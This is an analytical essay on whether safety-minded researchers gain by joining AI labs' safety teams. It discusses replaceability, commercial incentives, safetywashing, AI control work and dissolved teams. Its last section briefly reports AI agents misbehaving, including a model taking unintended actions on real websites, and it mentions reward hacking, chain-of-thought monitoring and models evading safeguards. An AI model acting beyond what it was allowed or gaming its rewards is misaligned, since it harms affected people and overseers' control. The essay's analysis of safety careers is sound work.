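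Both can be right, since an offer suggests that a gap exists and the number of applicants affects its size. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 10 applicants is on average 0.54 standard deviations ahead of the second best. With 100 applicants, the gap is 0.36, so having ten times as many applicants shrinks it by only a third. If a few people are far more productive than everyone else, the gap may not shrink at all. The number of applications is also a poor guide to the number of serious rivals. Shah complained of a "deluge of AI-assisted applications", which had made his team less willing to advertise openly.

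Besides the size of the gap, the choice depends on what you and the runner-up would each do elsewhere, and on whether the lab would fill the post without you. Suppose you would produce 1.0 units of value in the job and 0.6 elsewhere, while the runner-up would produce 0.8 in the job and 0.5 elsewhere. If you join, the total is 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5. If you decline and the lab hires the runner-up, the total is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so joining adds 0.1. If the post would otherwise stay empty, the total without you is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so joining adds 0.4.

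When the lab would have filled the post anyway, joining helps only if your lead over the runner-up is larger in that job than it would be elsewhere. In this example, the lead is 0.2 at the lab and 0.1 elsewhere. An offer is evidence of a lead at the lab, but someone who is more able in general will have a lead in both places. Interviews are also partly luck. If half of the 0.2 lead the lab saw was luck, your real lead there is 0.1, the same as elsewhere, and joining gains nothing.

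A commenter on the forum post gave two other reasons for joining: the runner-up probably cares less about safety, and money for safety work outside the labs is so scarce that someone who turns down a lab may end up doing no safety work. The table covers these claims separately.

| Assumption | Gain if the lab would have hired the runner-up | Gain if the post would have stayed empty |
|---|---|---|
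| Original numbers | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Runner-up would produce 0.95 in the job | −0.05 | 0.4 |
| Runner-up cares less: 0.4 in the job, no safety work elsewhere | 0 | 0.4 |
| Same runner-up, and you would find no safety work elsewhere | 0.6 | 1.0 |

In this example, a less committed runner-up doesn't strengthen the case for joining. If you decline, the lab gets a weaker researcher, but the runner-up does safety work they otherwise wouldn't have done. The commenter's argument depends mainly on the shortage of outside funding, and a candidate with a firm offer from METR or a government institute can disregard that shortage.

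Whether the post would stay empty if the candidate turned it down often matters more than any of this. A team with a fixed number of places will usually hire the runner-up, while a team that takes everyone above a certain standard may hire nobody in their place. A candidate can ask the hiring manager which kind of team it is.

### When AI does more of the research

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised that work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The estimate covers all research and development, so the share for safety research could be higher or lower.

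Shah expects AI to help safety research about as much as it helps capabilities research, because the alignment work he favours consists of similar experiments. This would require the company to devote enough computing power to safety. In 2025 he guessed that extra people would help his team far more than extra computing power. That may become less true as AI uses computing power to do more of the work that people used to do.

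AI may also increase the importance of people who get changes adopted. Suppose a project takes six months of experiments and six months of testing, negotiation and integration. If AI makes only the experiments ten times faster, the project takes 6.6 months, with 91% of that time spent getting the result into use. Another person who designs experiments would then save very little time. AI may speed up testing and integration too, but a manager still has to agree to the change.

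AI's effect on replaceability depends largely on whether it makes candidates more alike. If it makes everyone ten times as productive, in the lab and outside, every number in the original example grows tenfold and joining gains 1.0 instead of 0.1. If only lab staff become more productive, because they can use unreleased models, joining gains 1.9. But if everyone becomes ten times as productive and AI also closes the gap between you and the runner-up in the lab job, joining loses 1.0, because your remaining advantage is in the work you gave up.

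Nanda thought in September 2025 that language models were good at junior-level work but poor at expert work, and that working in a huge shared codebase would be among the harder skills to automate. On that view, AI would narrow the differences between junior applicants first, and an engineer who can get changes merged into such a codebase would stay hard to replace for longer. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so that advantage may not last long.

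## Do commercial incentives cancel the gain?

A researcher can be hard to replace and still change little if the company chooses its safety work for commercial reasons. Critics of lab safety jobs argue that the company would do profitable safety work anyway and won't use the unprofitable kind. Some add that either kind may do harm by helping the company build dangerous AI sooner or look more careful than it is.

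### Profitable safety work

In Neel Nanda's interview with 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin pointed out that safety work which makes a model more useful is "on the critical path" to something the company can sell. The company would plausibly pay for such work whether or not any particular researcher was there.

Nanda agreed only in part, because he expects a company's last-minute fixes to be shallow. A prepared team can offer less proven methods that might work better, such as monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

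How much this reply is worth depends on how bad the hurried fix would be. Let *u* be the chance that the company wants a fix enough to use one, and *q* the chance that it would then have produced its own without the safety team. Let *f* be the value of that hurried fix as a fraction of the prepared one. As a share of the prepared fix's full value, preparing it gains

gain = *u* × (1 − *q* × *f*)

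The numbers in this table are invented.

| Effect of the work on profits | *u* | *q* | Gain if the hurried fix is as good (*f* = 1) | Gain if it is half as good (*f* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs money | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Breaks even | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Makes money | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

Wiblin's objection holds if hurried fixes are as good as prepared ones, and the best projects are then those the company is indifferent to. But if hurried fixes are half as good, the best projects are the profitable ones.

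There is little evidence about *f*. Nanda's main example, deception, is a prediction, and he named no case in which a company's late fix had failed. Google DeepMind's late start on jailbreaks shows that companies wait, but according to Rohin Shah, the delay did little harm.

### Unprofitable safety work

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, wrote that most labs' safety teams exist mainly to make the public less afraid and to stop models from disobeying in ways that limit their usefulness. If so, it hardly matters whom they hire. Another commenter called this "very false" at Google DeepMind and Anthropic and "fairly false" at OpenAI, and had no strong view of other labs. This second commenter thought a team's impact depends on how well it finds safety measures that the rest of the company won't resist. The first commenter then partly conceded the point about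 the Google DeepMind and Anthropic teams, but still thought their companies used them mostly for reassurance. Neither listed what the companies had adopted, so the exchange mostly shows that informed people disagree.

The second commenter's example was bioterrorism, where prevention is already in a company's commercial interest because no company wants its model to help with an attack. The harder case is a measure that costs money and guards against a danger customers can't see.

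Nanda's answer is to start with a technique that other people in the company want for their own reasons. For example, monitoring a model's chain of thought for reward hacking improves the product, so colleagues will help get it deployed. Once the code is running and people are used to it, a safety team can ask for a small addition instead of a new system. This could get a good deal of unprofitable work adopted, but it won't help with measures that don't build on a profitable one, such as delaying a launch.

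### When a small team is a sign of low priority

A small team may be small because the company doesn't much want its work. On the logarithmic curve, the next hire adds roughly *k*/*S*, where *S* is the size of the team and *k* includes the chance that the company uses what the team produces. Suppose a company that cares half as much hires half as many people and uses half as much of their work. Then *k* is proportional to *S*, and *k*/*S* is the same for every team. The ninth member of one team adds as much as the 201st member of another, so joining a small team has no advantage.

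Joining a small team therefore gives a new hire leverage only if the team is smaller than you would expect from the company's interest in its work. This can happen when a team is new or can't find qualified people. Shah's claim that people are his team's main bottleneck fits the second explanation. An applicant can ask whether the team has approved posts it can't fill, or good candidates it isn't allowed to hire.

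Shlegeris, who works on AI control at Redwood Research, considers an extreme case in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). Ten people at an AI company worry about misalignment, the danger that an AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend, while the company says it cares about the problem but does little. They can do as they like only while the company finds it easier to tolerate them than to fire them. Their measures have to use few resources and must not make anyone else's work harder. Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could still reduce the risk substantially.

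He sometimes imagines the ten people with 3% of the company's computing power, a figure that readers of *Ten people on the inside* disputed. One reader, who had persuaded him to raise it, explained that ten people among about 1,000 researchers would naively get 1%, but might get more because managers could see other reasons for some of their projects. Another commenter, apparently Shah, also started from 1% but went down to 0.3%. He argued that safety work needs less computing power than capabilities work, and that the company would value it less than whatever its other researchers were doing. He thought 0.3% was enough for useful work. His main objection was that almost anything useful would disturb other people's work, and he expected ten safety researchers picked at random to achieve little.

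The dispute matters for an eleventh hire. If the safety team's computing power grows with headcount, the new hire adds to it. If the company has capped it, the new hire takes a share of what the other ten had.

### Careful and careless companies

Wiblin asked Nanda whether a safety-minded engineer should join a careful company or one where few people share their concerns. Nanda answered "somewhere in the middle". He wants every frontier lab to have an excellent safety team. But he thinks many people would do little good at the less careful labs, though some could do a lot.

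Nanda thinks the people who succeed there know how to get things done in an organisation and can find their own openings. They are also comfortable with colleagues who disagree with them about important things. He expects someone who finds this a daily strain to burn out, and to be less diplomatic until then. They can also hold on to their own views when nobody around them agrees. Nanda finds this last part hard himself, and advised anyone who is no better at it than he is not to work there.

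xAI may be such a company. Ha (2026), in *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?*, relayed a former employee's claim that Elon Musk was "actively" trying to make the company's chatbot, Grok, "more unhinged". At least 11 engineers and two co-founders had announced that week that they were leaving. People who have left a company may have grievances, and this is one person's account. But if it is accurate, a fourth member of xAI's safety team would be working against the wishes of its owner, and no formula based on team size would make up for that.

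Anthropic is near the other end. A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* excluded it from the argument because many people there would already try to implement reasonable safety techniques, so one more would add much less. The commenter thought it might still be a good place to do research that other companies can use. An engineer who chooses Anthropic over the other lab therefore has a better chance of making some difference but gives up a small chance of making a very large one.

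### Can safety work do net harm?

Remmelt's 2024 post calls technical safety research at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic harmful on expectation, for four reasons:

- Researchers can't invent general ways to contain AI as fast as their colleagues make models more complex and connect them to the outside world.
- Techniques for inspecting and aligning models help engineers turn them into products, and research on dangerous capabilities can inspire people to build them.
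- Under competitive pressure, managers can order safety staff to do work they never signed up for.
- A visible safety team helps the company recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and win customers.

The last of these is safetywashing, the use of safety work to make a company look careful without making its AI safer. On the third, Remmelt reported a secondhand claim that Google managers were making DeepMind safety researchers spend some of their hours on Gemini, but could not confirm it. Even if true, the claim would be ambiguous, because Shah wants people who can get safety measures into Gemini, and some of those hours may be the work they were hired to do.

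Another writer, on the Effective Altruism Forum, always answers "No" when software engineers ask whether to work at a frontier lab. The writer doesn't expect the labs to force safety researchers into capabilities work, but argues that most of the safety work itself "enables or excuses continued scaling" and leaves the hard problems of alignment unsolved. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is an alignment technique that was also a breakthrough for chatbots that companies could sell.

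The same writer credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark research, but doesn't expect one more researcher to improve the odds much. The writer also doesn't think an insider can count on being able to raise the alarm, because labs will keep their most sensitive information for senior staff, a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and there may never be a single event clear enough to justify using it. The writer recommends working in policy or at organisations such as METR or Redwood Research.

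Nanda takes nearly the opposite view, telling 80,000 Hours that safety work that does nothing for capabilities is probably bad safety work, since customers also want a model that does what they ask. He makes an exception for evaluations, which help in a different way. For everything else, he asks whether a project advances safety more than it advances capabilities in general, and he thinks one that advances both a lot might be excellent.

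Nanda's test is sensible, but it doesn't settle the argument, because the answer depends on how much harm faster capabilities progress does. The same is true for programmes that train safety researchers. A project that speeds up safety research by 10% and capabilities research by 2% does net harm if a 1% gain in capabilities hurts more than five times as much as a 1% gain in safety helps. The writer who always answers "No" could accept the test and conclude that most lab research fails it.

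Projects also differ in how much they help capabilities. On LessWrong, the commenter who doubted the safety teams worried that interpretability gives capabilities researchers better hunches. Another commenter replied that the big advances had come from other work, such as the effort to run more computation in parallel that produced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It is also hard to advance a field by accident when a hundred well-funded people are trying to do it on purpose. That reply is fairly convincing for interpretability so far, though the second commenter accepted that interpretability might yield capabilities insights once it succeeds. The same defence would not work for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies adopted because it made their products better.

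Safetywashing is a different problem because it depends on how the work looks. One reader took the argument to be that better safety teams improve a lab's reputation much more than its safety. The reader agreed that the conclusion would follow if this were true, but doubted that it was, partly because AI control might turn out to be useful.

Outsiders can't easily check which effect is larger. Zvi Mowshowitz criticised Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, partly because the bar for calling a model dangerous seemed to rise as the models improved. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah replied that his team had learned more about the threats and built stricter tests, but admitted that this is hard to distinguish from moving the goalposts. He also said he refuses requests to spend resources just to show concern, because they take time from work that makes AI safer. At the time, his team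 was hiring an engineer to run its dangerous-capability tests and write these reports. That engineer would protect the public, rather than just reassure it, only if a bad result would stop a launch.

A commenter on Remmelt's post applied the replaceability argument to harm. If a safety-minded applicant turns the job down, someone less qualified takes it and the safetywashing continues, "just marginally less effectively". This is a good defense of a junior engineer, because a company gets most of the reputational benefit from having a safety team at all and very little from its 41st member. It is weaker for a famous researcher, whose name the company can advertise. It also weakens the case for taking the job, since the replacement may do much of the same good as well.

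Remmelt thinks it is a mistake to look at one applicant at a time, because if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations all stopped recommending lab jobs, a whole community would see that the labs had lost the community's support. This argument concerns what advisers should do, and it gives a single applicant much less reason to refuse a job. A staff member replied for 80,000 Hours that the organisation did not consider lab safety research harmful on balance, and that for some readers even a lab job outside safety could be the best next step. The staff member referred to the organisation's guide for the reasons and did not answer Remmelt's four points one by one.

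### Dissolved teams, a pledge and a resignation

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. The company dissolved the team and moved the remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. He then joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of work.

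When it announced the team, OpenAI also pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to the problem of aligning superintelligence. That amount was fixed, so it would shrink as a share of the total as the company acquired more computing power. If the total doubled every year, the pledge would be only 2.5% of it by the fourth year. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never came close to getting its share and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests. The pledge covered the problem rather than the team, so OpenAI could in principle have counted work done elsewhere in the company.

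This is the strongest evidence that a company can withdraw its support after a researcher has joined. The team lasted about ten months, so a project that needed six months of experiments and six months of integration would not have reached a product. But the team's published research remained available to everyone, and Leike took his skills to a competitor. One hire's work can quickly lose its chance of being used in a company's models, but it may still have value, and the same might not happen at Google DeepMind.

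OpenAI disbanded another group, Mission Alignment, in February 2026, after sixteen months. Despite its name, it mainly explained the company's mission to staff and the public. Its six or seven members moved to other teams, and its leader, Josh Achiam, became the company's chief futurist. The group's closure is weak evidence about a job in technical safety research.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned the same month and wrote in a public letter that "the world is in peril". He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but did not accuse the company of a particular failure. He also listed his achievements there, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that Anthropic had put into use. Critics can fairly cite the letter as a sign of pressure inside a company known for caution, but it is also a departing employee's testimony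 that safety research there had reached a product.

Shah would not have relied on OpenAI's pledge. He told 80,000 Hours that a company can get out of a public commitment if it wants to. Anthropic softened the strong commitments in its first Responsible Scaling Policy in later versions. Shah approved of the change because the best course of action shifts as research advances. For example, a few years ago many people wanted to train models on more alignment research so that the models could help with it. Opinion has since moved towards filtering that material out, partly because it could teach a misaligned model how to evade its safeguards. Shah trusts Google more than its rivals because it is so wary of making promises, but he works there and is not a neutral judge.

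A non-binding policy can still shift resources while it lasts, as Anthropic's did when its security team asked for more staff. But for an applicant, the computing power a team used last year is better evidence than the amount its company has promised.

### After the incidents of 2026

Companies may now want more safety work for their own reasons. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. CBS News reported that month that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. Anthropic quickly took the burdensome precaution of suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

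It is harder to tell whether the incidents have led to more hiring. In December 2025, Shah said that his team had a couple of roles open and that Google DeepMind was hiring quite a bit less than Anthropic and OpenAI. By July 2026, Farquhar and Shah were recruiting for multiple roles across all the team's areas. The incidents of May and June might explain the change, but so might a larger budget or the growing demands of putting research into practice. The subpoenas can't explain it, because they became public three months after this recruiting. OpenAI, where the incidents happened, merged safety into its research organisation that July as its head of safety left, which could give safety staff more influence or less.

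If demand has risen, one hire could have either more or less effect. Stronger demand moves a project from the middle row of the table to the bottom row, because the company becomes more likely both to use a fix and to make its own. The gain falls from 0.25 to 0.09 when hurried fixes are as good as prepared ones, but rises from 0.38 to 0.50 when hurried fixes are half as good. An engineer who joins to stop agents from wandering onto government websites will probably find many colleagues already working on the problem, while one who works on a failure that hasn't yet embarrassed anyone will have fewer colleagues on it and a harder time getting the fix adopted.
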